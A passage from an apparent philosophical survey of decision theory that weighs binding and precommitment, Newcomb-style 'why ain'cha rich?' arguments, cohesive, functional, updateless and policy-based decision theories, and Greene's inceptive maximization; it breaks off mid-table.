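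The puzzle is easier if Eve chooses all her pieces at once. Satan might still argue that each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest, so her selection should include it. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that such arguments are reliable only when there are finitely many options. If a pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of shoes and socks, the best outfit includes them. But Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece. She should take some large finite number, such as a million.

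If she chooses one piece at a time, a plan to take a million won't help, because after the millionth piece she will still be free to take another and will have the same reason to do so. Binding herself at the start would turn the whole series into a single choice, but the binding would have to be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with pointing out that even a tiny chance of lapsing would ruin her. If she had a one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others, she would accept infinitely many with probability 1.

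To make Eve's behaviour seem less foolish, Arntzenius and colleagues replace her with an infinite line of advisors in separate cubicles. Each advisor decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Advisor 37 can't influence any of the others, so he does best for her by accepting piece 37. None of the advisors has made a mistake, yet between them they get Eve expelled. (An advisor who followed EDT and thought the others were like him might refuse his piece, since that would be evidence that they were refusing theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept CDT, reject this reasoning.)

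They conclude that Eve is rational too. Each of her choices is rational, and they deny that a series of choices must meet any further standard, because people only ever face one decision at a time. In their view, rational people are sometimes punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

If that is right, it may undermine a common way of showing that someone is irrational. Philosophers often argue that circular preferences are irrational because a trader could take all the agent's money through a series of exchanges, each of which the agent welcomes. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that agents in Eve's position can be exploited similarly, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. They consider binding as one possible solution, and conclude that if the solutions they consider fail, such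 "money pump" arguments are invalid.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalised the idea behind this defence as the Binding Principle, and Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed that he had understood them. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

The principle needs a restriction, which Elga suggested. Imagine a theory that tells agents to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they can't. Its terrible advice affects only agents who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse the theory for that reason. Meacham therefore suggests restricting the principle to theories whose advice depends only on the agent's beliefs, values and available acts.

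With that restriction, the principle would imply that neither EDT nor CDT is to blame for Eve's expulsion. In the argument over who gets rich in Newcomb's problem, it would help EDT much more than CDT.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Defenders of EDT take the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem as evidence that their theory gives better advice.

The usual answer comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped develop CDT. They said that if a good predictor of behaviour richly rewards irrational acts in advance, irrational people will be rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. Any theory will classify the acts it forbids as irrational, and a defender of EDT will deny that an act can be irrational if it predictably goes with such a large reward.

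In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines an observer who puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. A blue-eyed man takes one box every month and a green-eyed man takes both. The blue-eyed man gets far richer, even though he throws away $1,000 each time. If Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, Wells argues, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have this property and so get better opportunities. Their wealth therefore doesn't show whether they choose well.

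Schwarz makes a similar point in a blog post, *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021). A one-boxer who wins a million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who wins a thousand chose between nothing and $1,000. He imagines hosting a dinner where known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would judge the theories by who ate better. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, rather than having it.

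These comparisons are unlikely to persuade a defender of EDT. Someone who knows the colour of her eyes learns nothing about the box from her choice, so under EDT she should take both boxes in Wells's example, as he acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, however, an agent's choice is strong evidence about the contents. Schwarz thinks we should compare only people who face the same contents, but he admits that he can't justify this without assuming what is in dispute. He doesn't think his opponents can justify their comparison either, and concludes that "why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question.

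### When EDT's followers are poor too

A more ambitious reply is to find cases where following EDT also makes people poor. Gibbard and Harper did this by making both boxes transparent. CDT and EDT then agree that the agent should take both boxes, whatever she sees. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find one box empty and leave with $1,000. Someone who would take only one box, whatever she saw, would usually find the million, so EDT also fails if theories are judged by how rich they make their followers.

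This reply fails under the Binding Principle. If an agent who follows EDT can bind herself before she sees the boxes, she will bind herself to taking only one box. She ends up poor only if she cannot bind herself, so by the principle her poverty is not an objection to EDT.

An agent who follows CDT will bind herself to one box if she can do so before the prediction, so the principle might seem to excuse CDT in the original problem for the same reason. Meacham blocks this excuse by supposing that the predictor made the forecast before she was born. Nothing she does can influence the forecast, so according to CDT, binding herself to one box would only cost her $1,000. She therefore leaves with $1,000, having chosen not to bind herself when she could have. An agent who follows EDT would still choose to be bound, because that would be evidence of a favourable prediction.

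The table shows what each agent usually wins. The agents who can bind themselves get the chance to do so after they are born but before they see any boxes.

| Boxes and time of prediction | EDT, no binding | EDT, binding | CDT, no binding | CDT, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One opaque box, prediction after the chance to bind | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One opaque box, prediction before birth | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
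| Transparent boxes, prediction after the chance to bind | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes, prediction before birth | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An opponent of EDT could respond with a case in which the agent never has the chance to bind herself while ignorant of what is in the boxes. Suppose that her first beliefs already include what the boxes contain. Even if she can bind herself, she will take both boxes and will usually be poor. Meacham answers that this isn't the same objection, because she never expected that taking one box would make her rich. But Meacham is then measuring her prospects by what she expects given each choice, as EDT does. Schwarz raises a similar objection to Ahmed's defense of EDT, which counts only what the agent can foresee from her own evidence.

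An agent who can't bind herself may be able to keep herself ignorant instead. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent will see inside the opaque box unless she pays a fee. Under EDT she should pay, because she knows that she will take both boxes if she sees inside and only one if she doesn't. If the predictor is 90% accurate, paying is worth it for any fee up to $799,000. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain a similar payment as a substitute for commitment. The agent would rather commit her later self to one-boxing without paying, but she can't.

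### The baseball bets

Frank Arntzenius later proposed a case in which followers of CDT seem to do better than followers of EDT. The Yankees and the Red Sox are going to play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game, the agent must make one of these bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | wins $1 | loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | loses $1 | wins $2 |

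Before she bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether her bet will win, but not which team will.

Without the predictor, both theories would recommend the Yankees, for an average gain of 70 cents a game. Meacham explains that an agent who follows CDT ignores the predictor, whose announcement has no influence on the game, and backs the Yankees every time. She can expect to be $7 ahead after ten games. An agent who follows EDT reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees. So she backs the Red Sox every time, and over ten games she can expect to win once, lose nine times and finish $7 down.

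Before the predictor says anything, EDT would recommend that she bind herself to betting on the Yankees. Under the Binding Principle, this loss therefore doesn't count against EDT either, and Meacham concludes that if we accept the principle, the argument from riches favours EDT after all.

The baseball case may not help CDT much even without the principle. Ahmed and Price (2011) argue in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the case is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong set of acts. Wells explains that the averages are a problem because Red Sox backers win more than Yankees backers among people told they will win, and lose less among people told they will lose. Backing the Red Sox looks worse only before the predictor has spoken, and at that point EDT doesn't recommend it.

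Wells also shows that an agent who knows she follows CDT can't count on winning the $7. Under CDT, she should back the Yankees only if she thinks they have more than a 2/3 chance of winning. Suppose the predictor says she will lose. If she is confident that she will back the Yankees, she must be equally confident that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT she should back the Red Sox. But if she expects to back the Red Sox, she must expect the Yankees to win, so she should back the Yankees. Arntzenius avoided this by assuming that she has no beliefs about which bet she will make, which is hard to reconcile with her knowing that she follows CDT.

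### Would a coin or a contract excuse the advice?

CDT's recommendations cycle in the same way in Death in Damascus, another of Gibbard and Harper's cases. A man must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Death chose weeks ago which city to wait in, based on a highly reliable prediction of where the man will go. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think he would be safer in Damascus, and vice versa.

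Reed Richter turned this into a series of choices. The man starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until he begins to expect Death there, turns round, and keeps doing this until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He spends four hours thirsty and tired for nothing. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there. Under the Binding Principle, his inability to bind himself is therefore to blame for the wasted hours, rather than CDT.

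Meacham follows the principle this far and then rejects it. He argues that a decision problem is defined partly by the acts available, so giving Eve a way to bind herself puts her in a different problem. The fact that she would be fine there doesn't make it any less troubling that EDT and CDT lead her to disaster in the problem she actually has.

Meacham compares this with a defence of CDT that relies on randomizing. If the man could choose his city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, CDT's recommendation would no longer keep changing. But the coin would also change his situation drastically, giving him a 50% chance of survival when he was almost certain to die, and he still needs advice if he doesn't have one. Meacham points out that omniscience would help him too, but we don't ignore a theory's bad advice just because an omniscient agent would never be affected by it.

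A defender of EDT or CDT might argue that "ought" implies "can", so it is unfair to blame any particular decision theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. Meacham finds this plausible, but it doesn't help standard decision theory, because other theories can avoid these results without binding. For example, a theory could tell Eve to stop wherever she would have bound herself to stop. Similarly, the man on the road to Damascus doesn't need a coin if he follows EDT, which doesn't change its recommendation each time he changes his mind.

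Schwarz has some sympathy for the other side. He accepts the comparison with randomizing but draws the opposite conclusion from it, since he has argued elsewhere that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomize. Perhaps they need to be able to bind themselves too. If so, Eve is expelled because of her own shortcoming, and her expulsion doesn't show that following the theory would harm an ideally rational agent. This goes further than Arntzenius and colleagues, who denied that an inability to bind oneself is a defect of rationality. It also offers little help to people who can't bind themselves and want to know what to do. Meacham makes this complaint about randomizing, and it applies equally to binding.

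### Losing a fair game

Wells has a further objection to the Binding Principle, based on a game in which nobody gets better opportunities than anyone else. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. It is the same box either way, so paying seems foolish. But a predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and has turned a light on or off accordingly:

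| | Predictor expects her to take it for nothing | Predictor expects her to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

She can look at the light before deciding about the box, but if she prefers not to, she must pay a fee of $2,000.

Suppose she follows EDT and sees that the light is on. Paying for the box would be evidence that the predictor expected her to pay, in which case the light can be on only if the box contains the cheque. With a 99% accurate predictor, paying has an expected value of about $2,900 and not paying about $2,700. If the light is off, not paying is evidence that the box contains the bill, and the values are about −$3,700 for paying and −$3,900 for not paying. EDT therefore tells her to pay $3,000 whatever she sees, which would lose her $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she pays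 the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light and takes the box without paying the $3,000, losing $1,000 on average. An agent who follows CDT looks at the light, takes the box without paying, and gains $1,000 on average.

An agent who follows EDT would do just as well as one who follows CDT if she could bind herself to skip the fee and take the box for nothing. A supporter of the Binding Principle can therefore say that the agent loses only because she can't bind herself. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either and still come out ahead, so the inability to bind can't explain why followers of EDT do worse.

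This seems to me the most damaging objection to using the principle to defend EDT, though it is less relevant to Satan's Apple, where followers of both theories lose Eden.

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports that Ahmed considers Wells's comparison unfair because EDT and CDT agents have different evidence at the first stage, since each knows how she will choose later. Weatherson answers that the agents' evidence also differs in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent expects an empty box and an EDT agent expects a full one. Ahmed's standard would therefore rule out the original "why ain'cha rich?" argument as well.

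Weatherson then gives an example that avoids Ahmed's complaint. Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted what Chooser would say in either case but hasn't seen the coin, hears the answer and guesses how it landed. Chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
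| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible Chooser says "Up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "Down", since the demon will have predicted it and will guess tails, which pays 44. A Chooser who follows EDT therefore gets 40 or 44, an average of 42. Under Gallow's version of CDT, Chooser says "Up" after tails too. The answer then gives no information about the coin, so the demon guesses at random and Chooser averages 127.

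Before the toss, a follower of EDT would gladly bind herself to say "Up" both times. But Weatherson doesn't offer the case as an objection to EDT. If the 400 were less than 60, the follower of EDT would do better, although neither theory's advice would change. It would be odd to choose between the theories based on a number that doesn't affect what they disagree about. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

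### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham's example of a theory that doesn't need binding is cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do now what she would have bound herself to do at the start, if she had been able to. She evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which picks an act in every decision problem, by their cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

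Here *CS* is the proposition that she will act in accordance with a given strategy, *iu(w)* is the utility she initially gave to possibility *w*, and *ic(w : CS)* stands for her initial confidence in *w* given *CS*, which can be defined evidentially or causally, as with ordinary expected utility. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. She doesn't need willpower or a plan made in advance. Isaacs and Levinstein describe her as conforming to a "hypothetical prior plan".

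In the transparent-box case with a 99% accurate predictor, the evidential version makes taking one box whatever the agent sees worth $990,000, and taking both whatever she sees worth $11,000. If her strategy were to take one box when she sees the million and both when she doesn't, the predictor would be right whether or not it put the million in, and Meacham assumes that it would then leave the box empty. The best strategy is therefore to take one box whatever she sees.

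If she sees the million, she must leave the $1,000. If the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes and she sees an empty box, she must take the empty box and still leave the $1,000. Wells calls this sort of behaviour insane, and Meacham himself lists one-boxing here among the theory's counterintuitive consequences. The causal version gives the same advice only if her strategy could have influenced the prediction. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, the causal version recommends taking both.

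In Satan's Apple, cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop after a large number of pieces but doesn't require her to. There is no best strategy, so Meacham lets her follow any that comes close enough. For every piece, some such strategy includes it, so she could justify each acceptance by a different strategy and end up eating the whole apple. Meacham notes that the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman are stricter, because they can require her to stop where she planned to.

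Cohesive decision theory also gives bad advice to people who can't rely on themselves. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. EDT recommends staying at home. Cohesive decision theory recommends going, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. She would have bound herself to that strategy if she could, but she isn't bound to it, and the theory doesn't take this into account.

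### Why trust one's initial beliefs?

Several people complained to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable given her current beliefs rather than the ones she started with. He answered that the complaint is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximizing ordinary expected utility, the critic has assumed that standard decision theory is right. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent is already doing what is reasonable given her current beliefs.

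The theory also lets her take account of what she has learned. A strategy can have her carry an umbrella when she believes it will rain and leave it at home when she doesn't. Her initial beliefs determine which strategy is best, but what she does under that strategy depends on her current beliefs.

Meacham admits that it would be arbitrary to give such authority to whatever beliefs a person happened to have first. He prefers to interpret the initial credences as the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Another possibility is to use the initial credences of an ideal agent in her situation. He also offers a version that starts from her present state of mind:

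CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

This uses her current utilities, *u*, and averages over the initial credences she might have had, weighting each possibility *icᵢ* by how likely she now thinks it is. Like EDT and CDT, it makes her choice depend only on her current beliefs and utilities and the acts available, so nobody can dismiss the comparison as unfair for using facts that standard theories can't use.

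The critic can restate the complaint as an intuition about a case. An agent who sees that the box is empty knows that taking it alone will get her nothing, and it is hard to see why the prospects of a strategy should matter to her now. Meacham can't object to this appeal to intuition, because he thinks a decision theory is justified by how well its advice fits our intuitions. By that standard, cohesive decision theory does better than EDT and CDT in Satan's Apple, but arguably worse when the agent can see that the box is empty.

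Schwarz doubts that a one-boxing disposition is profitable in general. In his "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing for people who would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in this new problem, but natural two-boxers usually leave with $1,001,000 and natural one-boxers with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched or unfair than the original predictor. A reader of his post disagreed, arguing that people reward trustworthy characters all the time and rarely punish them.

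Cohesive decision theory can take the demon into account because each strategy covers every problem the agent might face. If both forecasters are 99% accurate, being a one-boxer gains her $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and costs her $980,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. If she could face only these two problems, the evidential version would recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if she initially thought she was at least slightly more likely to face the predictor than the demon.

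## Can it be rational to act as though one had committed?

Leong ended his post with advice for people who never had the chance to commit. They can still do what it would have been good to commit to, and they will then discover that they were committed to it all along. For example, a woman might first hear of Newcomb's predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. If she takes one box, she was effectively pre-committed to one box in Leong's broad sense. An accurate predictor will have predicted her choice, so she will probably find the million.

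A defender of CDT can agree with all of this. But if she takes both boxes, she will discover that she was committed to taking both, so the prospect of discovering a commitment doesn't favour either act. She would much rather discover that she was committed to taking one box, but the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and taking both pays $1,000 more in either case.

Defending Leong's advice requires a theory under which a commitment that would have been good gives the agent a reason to act as though they had made it. The best known are updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, and functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. Meacham's cohesive decision theory is closely related, but it leaves open whether a strategy matters as evidence about the prediction or as a cause of it.

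### Choosing the output of a procedure

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace Dai's theory to two ideas. One is that an agent should choose a policy before taking its observations into account, and then do whatever the policy prescribes for what it has observed. This is why the theory is called "updateless". Judged in advance, choosing a policy this way can't do worse than deciding after each observation, because one of the available policies is to do whatever looks best at that point.

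Choosing policies isn't enough if the agent still evaluates them by CDT, since a policy chosen today cannot influence a forecast made yesterday. The other idea is that an agent should think of itself as choosing the output of its decision algorithm, rather than a single physical act. Anything else that runs the same algorithm will produce the same output.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two identical programs that play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A program that follows CDT treats the other's act as fixed and defects, because defecting gets it 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does. Both programs do this, so each gets 1. A program that chooses its algorithm's output compares only two cases, both cooperating and both defecting, so it cooperates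 and gets 2.

FDT applies the same reasoning to predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, both will show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with a good model of the agent's decision procedure will usually reach the same answer as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it.

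They express the difference between CDT and FDT with an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. To apply it, the agent sets one variable in its model of the world to a chosen value and recalculates only what depends on that variable. Write *V* for the value of the outcome and E for its expected value. The two theories then tell the agent to choose the *a* that maximizes:

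CDT: E(*V* | do(act = *a*))

FDT: E(*V* | do(output of this procedure = *a*))

Under CDT, the agent changes its act and whatever the act causes. Under FDT, it changes the output of its procedure, and with it both the act and any accurate prediction of the act. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who follows FDT reasons like this:

1. My procedure's output determines what I do. It also determines what the predictor forecast, with 99% reliability.
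2. Suppose the output is "one box". The million is then there with probability 0.99, so I can expect $990,000.
3. Suppose the output is "both boxes". The million is then there with probability 0.01, so I can expect $11,000.
4. The first figure is higher, so the output is "one box".

An agent who finishes this calculation is 99% sure that the opaque box contains the million, and might be tempted to change its mind and take the $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that when the agent considers taking both boxes, it must again suppose that its procedure outputs "both boxes", and under that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

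They accept that the same reasoning applies when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in only if it expects the agent to take one box after seeing the million. An agent who sees the million then asks what its procedure should output when it sees a full box. If the output is "one box", the agent has a 99% chance of getting the million and a 1% chance of seeing an empty box and taking the $1,000, so it can expect $990,010. If the output is "both boxes", it can again expect $11,000. The agent therefore takes only the million and leaves the $1,000, even though it can see both.

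In his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that the rational choice here is to take both boxes, because this guarantees an extra $1,000. He grants that people who irrationally take one box usually leave with a million. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent.

### Lesions and predictors

FDT is more than EDT with a different justification. The two theories give the same figures in the original problem, but different recommendations in a problem that the philosopher Brian Skyrms devised. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The simplest version of EDT recommends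 not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT recommend smoking.

Yudkowsky suggested a way to tell the lesion from the predictor, which is to ask what a follower of CDT would bind herself to do. She would gladly bind herself to one box before the prediction, because this makes the million more likely. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this wouldn't protect her from the lesion. Under FDT, she takes one box and smokes without having to bind herself to anything. (Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on the lesion case itself, which they call "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion.)

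For Sobel's rich psychologist, the result of Yudkowsky's test depends on how he made his prediction. He may have based it on a gene. Suppose he used nothing else, and that the gene accurately predicts who will refuse his thousand-dollar bill. If the woman had bound herself on Thursday to refuse the bill, she would still have had the same gene on Friday, and he would have made the same prediction. He is therefore more like the lesion than like a second calculator, and by the test she should accept the bill. But if he had predicted her choice by modelling how she thinks, FDT would recommend refusing it, even if his predictions were no more accurate.

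Neal found that CDT's advice can depend on how a predictor works, and the same is evidently true of FDT. This isn't a fault in itself, but it can make FDT hard to apply. A psychologist who studies someone's childhood probably learns something about both how she reasons and traits that merely accompany her reasoning. Applying FDT requires a way to decide how much of the psychologist's accuracy comes from each. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a general method for this, and they describe finding one as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

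### Supposing the impossible

Another difficulty is that logic determines a procedure's output. If a procedure outputs "one box" when given a certain description of the situation, it does so in every possible world. To consider taking both boxes, an agent using that procedure must suppose something impossible, like 6,288 and 1,048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning. Their formula works only if the agent already has a model of what else would change if its output changed.

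They regard this as a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unproved conjectures, some of which must be impossible. But a mathematician doesn't know which conjectures are impossible, whereas an agent who follows FDT and understands Newcomb's problem is almost certain that its own output is "one box" and still has to reason about what would follow if it were "two box".

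Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT is no better off. In a deterministic world, the agent will perform only one act, yet a follower of CDT must still imagine performing others. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that FDT credits agents with a mysterious power over mathematics. But the cases aren't quite the same. Joan, who refused the psychologist's bill because her bus was coming, accepts it in possible worlds where the past was slightly different, whereas a given function has the same output for the same input in every possible world.

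### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. A defender of CDT will deny this for the reason Levy gave in reply to Gauthier: it can be worth binding oneself to an act that is not worth doing. Yudkowsky and Soares add that one would expect the correct decision theory to recommend its own use, and CDT does not.

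Suppose an agent who follows CDT can rewrite its own decision procedure at 11:30 a.m. In the afternoon, it will face Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. The predictor may have scanned the agent at 11:00, or it may scan it at noon. The agent will find out which before it chooses, so its new procedure can treat the two cases differently.

If the scan comes at noon, rewriting at 11:30 changes what the predictor finds. If the scan came at 11:00, the rewriting can't affect the forecast, and a procedure that takes one box merely gives up $1,000. Let *q* be the agent's probability that a scan at 11:00 would have led the predictor to put the million in. At 11:30, a follower of CDT values its options as follows:

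| New procedure | Scan at noon | Scan at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | $11,000 | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |
| Always take one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000*q* |
| Take one box only if the scan came after 11:30 | $990,000 | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |

The last procedure is at least as good as the others in both columns, so the agent adopts it. A predictor working from the 11:00 scan can foresee this, so *q* is only about 1%. The agent will probably leave with $1,000 if the scan was early and $1,000,000 if it was late.

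The Arbital entry *Son of CDT* describes the same pattern. The moment when the original agent writes the new program has "magical significance" for that program from then on. Any programs it later writes keep the same cutoff date, so they too treat information that a predictor gathered before then as beyond their influence.

Soares and Fallenstein show how arbitrary the date can be. In their example, an agent that follows CDT knows it is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If its only chance to rewrite itself comes just after the copying, it will leave itself unchanged and defect. It wants the same things at both times, and the only difference is what it thinks its choice can influence.

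The date can also cost an agent a lot of money. In another of their examples, a researcher has copied the original code of a wealthy AI system that trades stocks. He can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself after he has copied the code but before he decides. If the system were going to rewrite itself to refuse, he would discover this from the copied code and not release the virus.

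But if the system follows CDT, it regards what he finds in the old code as independent of its present choice. If it is sure he will expect payment and release the virus, it thinks refusing would cost $150 million and paying only $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would give up $49 million to avoid being rewritten as a system that refuses.

This is a problem for anyone who hoped that an agent with a poor decision theory would simply improve itself. It is also a good reason for a programmer not to give a system CDT if others may copy or inspect the code. A programmer who follows CDT would reach the same conclusion, since the choice of code will affect what others find. It is less clear whether this supports FDT as an account of rational choice.

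The agent that modifies itself at 11:30 does not adopt FDT. If the scan took place at 11:00, its successor takes both boxes, whereas a follower of FDT would take one, because the predictor's model and the agent's procedure would still have the same output. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns of the predictor only after the prediction, so it is in the same position as an agent scanned at 11:00. The argument from self-modification therefore does not support FDT in the case where the two sides disagree.

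Defenders of CDT can also say that rewriting oneself is a way of binding oneself, which they have always recommended when it comes early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the resulting inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses, so part of the dispute is evidently about how to use the word.

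A theory can't always recommend its own use. If an eccentric offered a million dollars to anyone who abandoned FDT by noon, a follower of FDT would have a good reason to abandon it. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming only that FDT is stable in fair problems, where the result depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however that person reaches the decision. The problem would be unfair if the predictor instead rewarded people for following a particular procedure, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet.

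They would also exclude Newcomb's Revenge, although Schwarz thinks its demon is no less fair than the original predictor. But the original predictor can reward someone for the choice she is making, whereas the demon pays her for what she would choose in another problem, which she may never face.

Fairness is hard to define precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how people act, but FDT agents always receive it, while CDT and EDT agents may not. Intuitively this is unfair to FDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to state a general rule that excludes it.

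### Keeping causes but moving the choice

Some philosophers have tried to justify one-boxing while still holding that a choice matters only through what it causes. In a 2012 paper, Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take one box. His model includes the agent's decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions, as a cause of her act. If the predictor's forecast also responds to that situation, an agent who evaluates the situation instead of the act alone can find a causal reason to take one box. Soares and Fallenstein credit Spohn with independently discovering the idea that an agent should evaluate more than its physical act.

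Spohn's approach works best when whatever settles the agent's choice is in place before the predictor examines her. It less clearly helps someone who first thinks about the problem afterwards, because her present beliefs and intentions formed too late to cause the prediction.

Barnett proposes policy-based causal decision theory, which keeps CDT's view that only causal dependence matters. Predictors and simulations respond to how an agent would act in a given situation, so Barnett adds the agent's policy to the causal model and has the agent choose the policy. The theory is meant to secure the benefits of FDT without requiring anyone to reason about impossible outputs. The agent must ignore some of what she has observed. Barnett accepts that this is counterintuitive but argues that it becomes a virtue when the agent needs to give others reliable assurances.

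Much depends on when the agent acquires her policy. If she acquires it while deliberating, it comes too late to have caused yesterday's forecast. If she already had it before the forecast, a defender of CDT will ask how she can still be choosing it. Barnett recognizes that the theory needs an account of what a policy is and when an agent has one.

According to Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, as Schwarz describes it, an agent should choose an act based on whether agents who do well in that situation are disposed to perform it. This seems to avoid FDT's impossible suppositions, because agents really do differ in their dispositions.

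Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which an agent surveys other decision procedures and imitates whichever would do best. They argue that this proposal faces the same difficulty. The predictor forecasts the agent's actual procedure, which includes the survey and the imitation. To count the million as a reason to imitate a one-boxer, the agent must still suppose that the predictor would have treated it as a one-boxer. It therefore has to ask what the predictor would have done if the agent's actual procedure had led to a different act.

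### Planning from the beginning

*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) starts from the defence that followers of CDT do badly only because they can't bind themselves. Greene says one could equally blame their lack of charm, since a sufficiently charming person could talk the predictor into paying her no matter what she was going to do. Greene thinks the predictor punishes people for what they are going to decide, not for being rational or lacking special abilities. A follower of CDT who would feel terrible about accepting the psychologist's bill will refuse it for that reason, and will probably get the million.

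McClennen's resolute choosers also get the million, but only if they hear about the predictor in time to make a resolution. Greene therefore wants a theory that doesn't require an actual commitment. Under his proposal, inceptive maximization, an agent should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected utility at the beginning. The agent works out what each plan would have caused from then on, so she refuses the psychologist's bill but is free to smoke in Skyrms's problem.

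To explain why she must go all the way back to the beginning, Greene adds a second psychologist to Sobel's story. This psychologist made her prediction before the first one did, and paid in a billion dollars if she expected the woman to accept the thousand-dollar bill. Both psychologists are 90% accurate. The best plan then depends on when one evaluates it. The table leaves out money that depends on predictions already made by then:

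| When one evaluates the plans | Plan to accept the bill | Plan to refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Before both predictions | $900,101,000 | $100,900,000 |
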